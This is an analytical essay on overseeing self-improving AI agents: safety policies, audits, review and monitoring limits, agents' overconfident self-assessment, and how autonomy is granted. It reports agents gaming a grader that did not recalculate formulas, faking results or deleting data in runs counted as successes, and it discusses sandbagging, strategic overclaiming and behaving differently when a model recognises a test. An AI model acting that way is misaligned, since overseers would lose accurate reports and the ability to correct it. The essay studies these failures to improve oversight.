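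Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is also voluntary. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3 had dropped the company's pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is weak because it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when people have the least time to check the work.

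In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

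A safety case improves on a threshold because the developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, and critics can challenge that explanation. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents rewrote their own code and prompts without training a model, so the guidelines would not have required documentation for their changes.

OpenAI has since described broader rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). The company reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. During research, when it is less sure of a model's aims, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and later it relies more on evidence that the model is aligned. It now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, which should include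 most agents that could modify themselves. This is OpenAI's own account, and the rules it describes do not treat every self-modification as a new stage that needs review.

### Checks from outside the company

Outside checks on developers differ greatly in force.

| Status | Measures |
|---|---|
| Law | Rules for frontier models in California and the EU, and audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Voluntary | The US government's risk framework, developers' own policies, and independent evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
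| Proposed or planned | Mandatory reporting on automated research, powers to halt experiments, shared capability thresholds, and an industry standards body |

A research agent used only inside a company could receive much less legal scrutiny than a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the California and EU rules, applies its risk assessments to models released externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around its oversight. Illinois's audits will come late if developers keep to their plans. The National Law Review notes that one developer expects to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

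In its voluntary guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to define who oversees an AI system and to remain able to shut it down. As the National Law Review argues, such oversight works only if the overseers understand the system, tests predict how it will behave, and a person still makes a decision at a point where it matters. Self-improvement makes the last condition harder to meet, because the current system may make the most important decisions about the next one.

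Independent evaluators could help with oversight if they work inside the company. They can ask to see a change before it takes effect, including changes to the tests, while an auditor who visits once a year sees a finished version and whatever records the company kept. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see, and access alone does not let them stop anything.

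Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) propose strengthening such arrangements in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They are concerned that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months. The authors include Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They signed in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers.

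InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes their proposals. Auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would have to report four things:

- how much of their research is automated
- how fast their models are progressing
- how they divide their research spending
- how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions

The last item comes closest to measuring autonomy. A company might automate 80% of its research without letting AI choose any research questions, or automate only 20% but let AI decide which successor to train. The paper also proposes safety requirements, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with the power to halt them. It acknowledges that hardware limits, diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation could prevent the acceleration it describes. Reporting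 would be useful in either case because it would show whether the acceleration was happening.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND take a similar view of the uncertainty and look for policy options that would perform well across a range of possible trajectories. They also note that laboratories do not systematically report how much computing they allocate to experiments directed by AI. That figure would usefully supplement the share of research that is automated, because an agent that chooses one $10 million experiment has more influence than one that chooses a thousand $100 experiments.

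In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared thresholds that no developer could pass without showing that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would focus on how well people and automated monitors can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

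Perplexity would be a poor measure of the kind of self-modification demonstrated so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without altering the underlying model, so that model's perplexity would have stayed the same. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal does not settle how it would be enforced.

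A standards body might settle some of these questions. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027. He doubts whether OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would be a large improvement on current practice.

### When approval becomes nominal

Most of these arrangements assume that a person who approves something understands it. Conitzer describes a process in which AI does all the work and people only supply more hardware or approve each step. He worries that at some point people will struggle to follow the process but will let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

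Conitzer compares this with a judge deciding on bail who learns that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk, and asks whether the judge will ever go against the program. He argues that if experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI making claims about an even more capable one. He gives no figures on how often judges overrule such programs, so the example illustrates the worry more than it supports it.

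People may also not know what to require before they approve recursive self-improvement. At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which it would be reasonable. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to understanding in depth how to align more advanced AI. He thinks the members disagreed because some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, while others pictured a system that thinks in ways people cannot grasp. He suggests that asking for human feedback in the second case might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

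The objection is therefore that people may be too slow and may also be unable to understand. There is already some evidence of the first problem. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. An engineer who once spent an hour a day reviewing code would need eight hours to review the same proportion at the same speed. The company warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up.

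The most direct way to deal with the speed of self-modification is to make the agent wait for review. If each change takes a reviewer two days to understand, five reviewers can handle about 12 changes in a working week, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 iterations would take more than six weeks. That delay is acceptable for important changes, but it doesn't help if a reviewer couldn't understand the change even with a year to study it.

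Competition also makes waiting difficult. Conitzer models a starker version of the choice, in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1, and each process that starts causes both parties an expected harm of *r*. The payoffs when *r* is 3/4 are as follows, with the first party's listed first.

| | Second party starts | Second party waits |
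|---|---|---|
| First party starts | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| First party waits | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Each party does better by starting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither started. The result changes if the risk is larger and a second process adds nothing to it, for example because either process would cause the same disaster. If *r* is 3/2, a party that expects the other to wait gets 0 by waiting and −1/2 by starting, so it should wait. If it expects the other to start, it gets −3/2 by waiting and −1/2 by starting, so it should start too.

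In the second game, each party needs good evidence about what the other is doing, which embedded evaluators and mandatory reporting could provide. OpenAI complained in its November proposal that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In the first game, such evidence is not enough, and waiting would require an enforceable agreement or a law.

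**Review of samples.** Reviewers can also examine a small sample of changes carefully instead of glancing at all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a week, of which 10 are harmful, and people review 50 at random. They have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one harmful change. If they recognise only a third of the harmful changes they see, their chance of catching at least one falls to about 15%.

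Reviewing a sample of an agent's changes is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A company can find more by reviewing every change that touches tests, permissions or training data, and sampling the rest. It must still sort the changes correctly, and a reviewer who cannot follow the work will learn little from any sample.

**AI-assisted review.** An AI reviewer can read everything, and some evidence suggests that it helps. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs had got past some of the company's best engineers, so catching a third would be useful, but the rest would still have got through. A Claude reviewer may also share blind spots with the Claude that wrote the code. The three AI reviewers in SICA all approved a change that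 made its code insecure.

Monitoring an agent while it works tends to produce false alarms when the monitor is designed to miss very few misaligned actions, as OpenAI's guidelines call for. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, people will receive about 100 false alarms for every real one. They may start dismissing alarms without looking, which would also make their approval nominal. Monitoring also costs money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new system at about 20%. OpenAI also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so monitoring may become less effective when people need it most.

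Some researchers would go further and have AI do the alignment research too. Conitzer welcomes help from AI but sees full automation as close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that takes over alignment research would be the last alignment work people did. If they got it wrong, they could not correct it later.

People may be able to approve an agent's limits instead of each step, without understanding everything it does. A reviewer who can't follow a new training method can still confirm that the agent used the agreed budget, that the tests were the same as last month, and that the old version can be restored. This is the main practical benefit of the five protections, because reviewers can check these facts with help from ordinary software instead of having to judge the agent's reasoning. An agent could still do harm within its limits, for example by producing a successor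 that passes every agreed test but has a fault nobody thought to test for.

A company can test whether its reviewers catch bad proposals by planting some, just as seeded checks plant bad outputs. If reviewers approve nearly all of the bad proposals, the company should withdraw some of the agent's freedom until review improves. But the test requires someone who can write a bad proposal and recognise it as bad, so it will fail in the case that worries Conitzer most, where no person can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

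## How well agents judge their own reliability

When people can't check everything an agent does, they may ask the agent how sure it is. The agent can predict before a task whether it will succeed, judge afterwards whether it did, or say that it is ready to do such tasks with less supervision.

Each kind of self-assessment requires different knowledge. To predict whether it will succeed at a task, an agent has to know how hard the task is and what it can do. To judge a finished result, it has to recognise its own mistakes, including those caused by gaps in its knowledge. An agent that declares itself ready for more autonomy is also making a claim about tasks that nobody has set yet. If it modifies itself before it gets those tasks, the claim applies to a version that has no track record.

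Mistakes also differ in their consequences. A coding agent that wrongly predicts success wastes an attempt, and one that wrongly approves its own patch lets a bug through. An agent that wrongly declares itself ready to work without review may let every later bug through until somebody notices.

### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its estimated chances of success match its results. For example, it solves about 70% of the tasks it gives itself a 70% chance of solving. It is overconfident if it predicts more success than it achieves.

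*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents predict success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software problems. For each of three models, one agent attempted the tasks and a second agent on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It made one estimate before the attempt, another after reviewing the finished patch, and a third after a review with instructions to look for bugs.

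| Model | Predicted before | Predicted after review | Predicted after bug hunt | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

With 100 tasks, the actual success rates have a standard error of four or five percentage points, so chance cannot explain gaps of 20 points or more.

An agent's estimates help people decide which patches to check only if they tend to be higher for its successes than for its failures. Good calibration would not guarantee this, since an agent that succeeds 35% of the time and always predicts 35% is well calibrated. The usual measure of how well estimates separate successes from failures is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is no better than guessing.

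After an ordinary review, this figure was 58% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. Before the attempt, it was 62%, 64% and 53%. Seeing the patch did not help, though the differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted that anyone could find the right setting name without outside documentation. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

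Estimates made during the work show why the two measures should be kept separate. Halfway through, Claude Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at 37% on average, much closer to the actual success rate of 27% than its earlier estimates. But its confidence had fallen about as much on tasks that would succeed as on tasks that would fail, and it scored only 52% at telling them apart.

### Learning from failure

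An agent might judge itself better once it has a record to learn from. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could accept or decline each one, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed, and it could see all its earlier decisions and results. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

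Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. This was presumably because it turned down the tasks it was least confident about, since it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. Every model still predicted success more than half the time, despite having failed half the time.

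Of these experiments, this one is the most like an agent declaring itself ready, because the models had to apply a record of earlier work to new work. The results are not encouraging, but the models had to answer without the hidden reasoning that many of them normally use.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite when a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.5 watched the work, so the direction of the change may depend on the model or on whether the agent is judging its own work in progress. Late changes in confidence did not predict the result well in either experiment.

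These models are now old, but more recent ones have the same problem to varying degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success rates on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a frontier model, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their performance fell. The smaller gaps for GLM-5.2 are a hopeful sign, though the tasks differ too much from the earlier ones for a direct comparison.

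### Reviewing finished work

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict which factual questions they would answer correctly. Work on self-correction without outside feedback was less promising. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, cites a survey that traced many reports of success to unfair evaluations.

Agents can check their code by writing their own tests, but these tests are not fully reliable. Reflexion, a system from 2023, had a false-positive rate of 16.3% on one set of Python tasks, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes the agent's own tests. An agent that misunderstands the task can write the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests.

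Outside feedback helps much more. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models compiler errors and test results after each attempt at real programming problems. The reasoning models kept improving over successive attempts. They fixed syntax errors and crashes far more easily than mistakes in logic, probably because an error message often shows where a crash happened but seldom shows why a method is wrong.

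When no such feedback exists, one can still tell the reviewer to look for faults. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, this instruction produced the best-calibrated estimates, at a cost of $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. However, it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so that model became more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. The drops were 8 and 16 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and 5 and 18 for Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that these two models did get better at recognizing failed patches, but the sample was too small to be sure.

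Reviewers can also become too harsh. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more elaborate prompts can make models more likely to fault correct code and to defend wrong verdicts with persuasive explanations.

A second opinion from another model may not help either. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the three models predicted before the attempts whether each task would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches above its own, by 19 points. Using a different model as the reviewer can therefore remove a model's bias towards its own work without removing the overconfidence.

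### When the grader changes too

Self-assessment becomes riskier when an agent learns from work it has approved itself. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained small code models over five rounds. In each round, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Some filters were outside checks, such as whether the code compiled. Others used the model's own signals, including how strongly it favoured the label "good" over "bad".

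In the clearest case, the model's scores for its own code rose while the code was correct less often. Pu and colleagues describe this as code reviews becoming more favourable, but the model produced only numerical scores.

Song and colleagues explain the danger with a simple formula. If *p*(*c*) is the chance that the model writes program *c*, and *r*(*c*) is the chance that the filter accepts it, then *c* makes up this share of the accepted programs:

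*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the overall acceptance rate. If the model gives the same score to everything it tends to write, *r*(*c*) is constant and equals *Z*, so *q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*). The filter then has no effect, and mistakes are as common in the training data as in the model's unfiltered output.

The experiment did not quite reach that point, because the self-scoring filter always kept the top quarter of the programs. Higher scores overall therefore did not let more code through, although they would have with a fixed pass mark.

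The final results also favour outside checks less than one might expect. The table gives the share of problems solved on one benchmark, HumanEval+, with the best filter of each type.

| Model | At the start | After five rounds without review | With an outside check | With the model's own signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
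| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every filter, though three of the four declined least with self-scoring. On another benchmark, MBPP+, the ranking of the filters often changed. The outside checks tested only whether code compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive, and code can pass them without solving the problem. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification. Their results support a narrower claim, that a model's rising scores for its own work are not evidence of improvement. They also show that a weak outside check can't compensate for unreliable self-scoring.

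Graders that evolve separately from the agent can also drift. Pu and colleagues cite research on graders that develop alongside an agent's skills, and warn that these graders may become more permissive without any gain in capability. They also report that when one model sets tasks and a closely linked model solves them, the two can increasingly agree on wrong answers.

Suppose half of an agent's outputs are good, and a grader passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so the agent scores 55%. If the grader later passes 50% of the bad outputs, the score rises to 70% even though the work is no better. A company can detect this by keeping a fixed set of old outputs of known quality and having each new grader mark them.

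A grader can change without drifting if something outside it stays fixed. Iacob and colleagues, whose method lets agents and evaluators evolve together, used human marks as the fixed reference for a grader of mathematical proofs. The grader wrote its own marking scheme and outperformed fixed graders with about a third as much search.

Even a fixed outside grader may have a fault that an agent learns to exploit. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) describes an agent that wrote reusable instructions for spreadsheet tasks. The grader checked the result stored with each formula but did not recalculate the formula. An earlier version of the agent discovered this and wrote an instruction to repair the text of the formulas and never recalculate them. The researchers then switched to a grader that recalculates every formula.

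### How much a pass is worth

The value of any assessment depends on how often it passes work that should fail. Suppose 700 of an agent's 1,000 skills are reliable. The agent's self-assessment passes 95% of the reliable skills and 60% of the unreliable ones. An outside test also passes 95% of the reliable skills, but only 10% of the unreliable ones.

| Assessment | Reliable skills that pass | Unreliable skills that pass | Chance that a passing skill is reliable |
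|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Self-assessment | 665 | 180 | 79% |
| Outside test | 665 | 30 | 96% |

The last column shows the share of passing skills that are reliable. For self-assessment, this is 665 of 845, or about 79%. The agent's approval raises confidence that a skill is reliable by only nine percentage points, even though the agent passes nearly all its reliable skills. If the company gave more freedom to every skill that passed self-assessment, about one in five of those skills would be unreliable, compared with about one in 23 under the outside test.

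The 60% figure is an assumption, but a plausible one. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, 62% of all predictions on failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success. The example is probably also generous about how well agents tell successes from failures. A yes-or-no judgement with these pass rates would score 67.5% on the measure of this ability, while the real agents scored between 51% and 58% after an ordinary review. Agents that can run their own code might do better.

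Adding the agent's own assessment to the outside test helps little. If their errors were independent, a skill that passed both would have a 97% chance of being reliable, compared with 96% for the outside test alone. If the agent also wrongly passed the unreliable skills that the outside test had passed, the figure would stay at 96%.

### Honest error and strategic misreporting

An agent that describes its abilities inaccurately may be honestly mistaken, or it may be misleading people to get something, such as more freedom or less scrutiny. Both can produce identical answers, so overconfidence alone is not evidence of deception.

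The contracts experiment helps distinguish honest error from deliberate overstatement. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, and that the models lost money by accepting bad contracts based on those estimates. A model overstating its chances to appear capable could still have declined the bad contracts. This is decent evidence of honest error in that setting, though it doesn't show how the same models would behave if a high estimate earned them more autonomy.

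Honest error is easier to correct than strategic overclaiming. If an agent predicts a 73% success rate but consistently achieves 35%, its supervisor can adjust for the difference. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction removed nearly all of GPT-5.2-Codex's average error. The correction did not make the agent better at telling good patches from bad ones, and the supervisor would need to redo it after the agent changed itself. A strategic agent could also learn the correction and raise its claims to offset it.

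An agent may have a reason to look less capable than it is, such as avoiding stricter safeguards that apply above a capability threshold. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". The rate of sandbagging is hard to measure because a deliberate failure can look just like an ordinary one.

Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence makes sandbagging harder to do well. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of the tasks in a test, believes it can solve 80%, and wants to score 40%. It fails half the tasks on purpose, expecting to solve 80% of the rest, but solves only 60% of them and scores 30%. The researchers infer from current models' overconfidence that they would miss their target by enough for testers to notice, but did not observe any sandbagging. Better calibration would make models' honest self-assessments more useful, but it would also make sandbagging harder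 to detect.

**Awareness of being tested.** Lermen cites measurements of Mythos Preview in which the model's internal state showed recognition of a test in 29% of transcripts. Someone who read only what the model wrote would have missed nearly all of them. The figure doesn't show how often the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

An outside test would lose much of its advantage if an agent behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. Suppose the agent recognises 29% of the tests of its unreliable skills and takes enough extra care to pass all of those. The outside test would then wrongly pass 36% of the unreliable skills instead of 10%, and the chance that a passing skill is reliable would fall from 96% to about 86%.

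Sandbagging and test awareness weaken self-assessment because the agent may not report what it knows. They also weaken outside tests, which depend on the agent trying as hard as usual and behaving as it would in ordinary use. An independent grader can therefore grade the answers accurately and still give a misleading picture of the agent. Hiding checks in ordinary work makes them harder for the agent to recognise, and comparing test results with a sample of real outputs can reveal a difference in behaviour.

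### Where self-assessment helps

An agent's self-assessment can be more informative when it fails a skill than when it passes one. In the example with 1,000 skills, self-assessment fails 35 reliable skills and 120 unreliable ones. A fail therefore lowers the chance that a skill is reliable from 70% to 23%, a much larger change than a pass produces.

This makes self-assessment useful for directing review. If people examine the 155 skills the agent doubts, they will find 120 unreliable ones, compared with about 47 if they chose 155 at random. They still need to sample the skills the agent approves, because those include the other 180 unreliable ones.

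When an agent expresses doubt also affects how much weight that doubt deserves. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, growing doubt during a task was almost useless, so a company that stopped work whenever confidence fell would have abandoned many good attempts. The researchers suggest using estimates made beforehand to choose which tasks an agent attempts, and a bug hunt to decide whether to accept the result, but they have not tested this combination.

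An agent's doubt is most useful when it comes with a reason someone can check. In one task, a patch added a new identifier to the list of fields a library website retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% and pointed out that another function would leave the identifier out of the output. The patch failed. A person could have verified that objection by reading the function, without trusting the agent's confidence.

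Similarly, an unnecessary request for help takes a few minutes, while failing to ask when help is needed can do much more harm. But the large overestimates by Qwen3.5-9B suggest that the agents that most need help may be the least likely to ask for it. A company can also accidentally discourage requests if it counts each one against an agent when deciding on its autonomy, because an agent that learns from those decisions may stop asking.

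## Whether the autonomy granted follows reliability

An agent's autonomy follows its reliability if agents with more freedom fail less often at the tasks they are now allowed to do alone, and if agents lose freedom when they begin to fail more.

Suppose a company lets one coding agent change its live database without approval but makes another ask first. The autonomy granted follows reliability if the first agent makes fewer harmful mistakes when it changes databases. A higher score at building web pages would not show that. If the first agent's mistakes later double and it still doesn't need approval, its autonomy no longer follows its reliability, even if the original decision was sound.

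Failure rates from ordinary use can't show on their own whether more reliable agents get more autonomy, because companies tend to give different work to agents at different levels. Two equally reliable agents might each fail at 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If one works alone on 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the other works under supervision on 100 easy tasks and 900 hard ones, their overall failure rates will be 2.9% and 18.1%. The agent with more autonomy would look far more reliable even though it isn't. Supervision can also hide failures, since people may fix mistakes before anyone counts them. A fair comparison needs similar tasks and a scorer who did not choose the agents' autonomy levels.

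### What a capability score leaves out

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures an agent's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%.

METR gets these figures by fitting a curve to an agent's results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

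1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two published figures imply a β of about 0.58, which gives the rest of this table.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last three rows extend the curve beyond the published figures, so they aren't reliable enough for a real decision. But they show how much the answer depends on the success rate a company needs. A company that left this agent alone with five-hour tasks because its horizon was about five hours should expect half of them to fail.

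Despite the gap between the figures, agents tend to get the same result when they repeat a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites two analyses of METR's data in which agents attempted the same task several times. In one, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. In the other, on average across models, the task length at which an agent had an even chance of succeeding in four out of four attempts was about 2.3 times shorter than its ordinary horizon.

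With that average, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a four-out-of-four horizon of about two hours. The horizon would be about 17 minutes if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and each attempt were independent. So much of the failure rate probably comes from particular tasks that an agent fails repeatedly. This is encouraging for graduated autonomy, because a company could let the agent work alone on the tasks it always solves. The company would still have to identify those tasks in advance, and neither a task's length nor an overconfident agent's own prediction is a good guide.

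Zhao shows that the same curves cannot support the conclusion some researchers have drawn from them, that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task. That conclusion might justify relaxing supervision after a good start. Suppose half of 100 tasks are easy, with a 5% risk of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% risk. About 28% of the tasks fail in the first hour, 21% of the remaining tasks fail in the second, and 15% of those still remaining fail in the third. The rate falls only because most of the hard tasks have already failed. An agent still working on a hard task is as likely to fail in its third hour as in its first.

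When Zhao used the repeated attempts to separate these effects, no model's results clearly pointed to a falling risk. For five frontier models in METR's original data, the results were evidence against a level or falling risk. This conclusion depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and in METR's newer data it changes with how people's task times were estimated. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the risk of failure grew as the work continued. It projects that success would fall from 42% over 8 steps to 24% over 100, but because of the growing risk it recommends planning for less success than that.

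### Whether reliability has kept up

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability separately from capability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each model on every task five times, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

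They measured consistency by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaging the results over all tasks. With the same 80% success rate, an agent that solves every task four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that always solves the same four-fifths of the tasks scores the maximum of 1.

Over 24 months, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy improved much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the request. A company that gave an agent more autonomy because a new model had raised its benchmark score would have little reason to expect a matching gain in reliability.

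However, two-ninths of the overall score reflects whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time, which matters for auditing and budgets but much less for harm. The score also leaves out rule violations, such as charging a customer the wrong amount. The newest models had markedly fewer of these violations, and they were better calibrated. They may well warrant some extra freedom in customer service, even though their overall reliability barely changed. The evidence for this is limited, since only 26 of the τ-bench tasks had trustworthy answers and a language model judged the violations.

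Agents can also do harm in runs that count as successful. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and Parmar, 2026) reports 6,967 mistakes in 2,518 agent runs across software engineering, computer use and science, or nearly three per run. In some of the runs that counted as solved, the agent had deleted data, corrupted systems or faked the result. A company that grants agents more autonomy for completing tasks would reward those runs too.

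Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability people demand should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but may be unacceptable if no one does. They suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandbox into real use. This would tie autonomy directly to reliability, though they do not say what the minimum scores should be.

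### How products and users set the level

Much of an agent's autonomy comes from the kind of product it is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in 2026, rated 30 deployed agents using the autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues, which describe the user's role. It places chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. For five of the 30, users could not easily step in once the agent had started. The same model can power both a chat assistant and a browser agent, so a difference in level between them reflects product design and is weak evidence of reliability.

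Users can also change the level themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how they did so in Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

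Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but longer turns could produce the same pattern. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting one turn, a turn with twice as much work has a 9.75% chance of being interrupted, even if the user pays no more attention.

The comparison may also be between different kinds of people. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

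The study's main omission is how often Claude made serious mistakes with and without automatic approval. It therefore shows that users gave Claude more autonomy as they became familiar with it, but not whether that autonomy matched Claude's reliability.

Figures from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence because they cover both autonomy and results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people giving Claude more freedom as it improved. But Claude itself rated how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded, and interventions would also fall if people stopped checking its work.

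Among companies that build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of those in complex ones. If agents fail more at complex tasks, people are giving them more autonomy where they are less reliable. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. The risk is smaller than these percentages suggest, because only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible.

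Anthropic also argues that models could handle more autonomy than they get. It contrasts METR's time horizon of nearly five hours with Claude Code's longest turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, and acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. METR's figure measures how long a person would need for a task, while the Claude Code figure measures how long Claude ran. The five-hour figure is also based on a success rate of only 50%. The comparison shows that the models have unused capability, but not that giving them more freedom would be safe.

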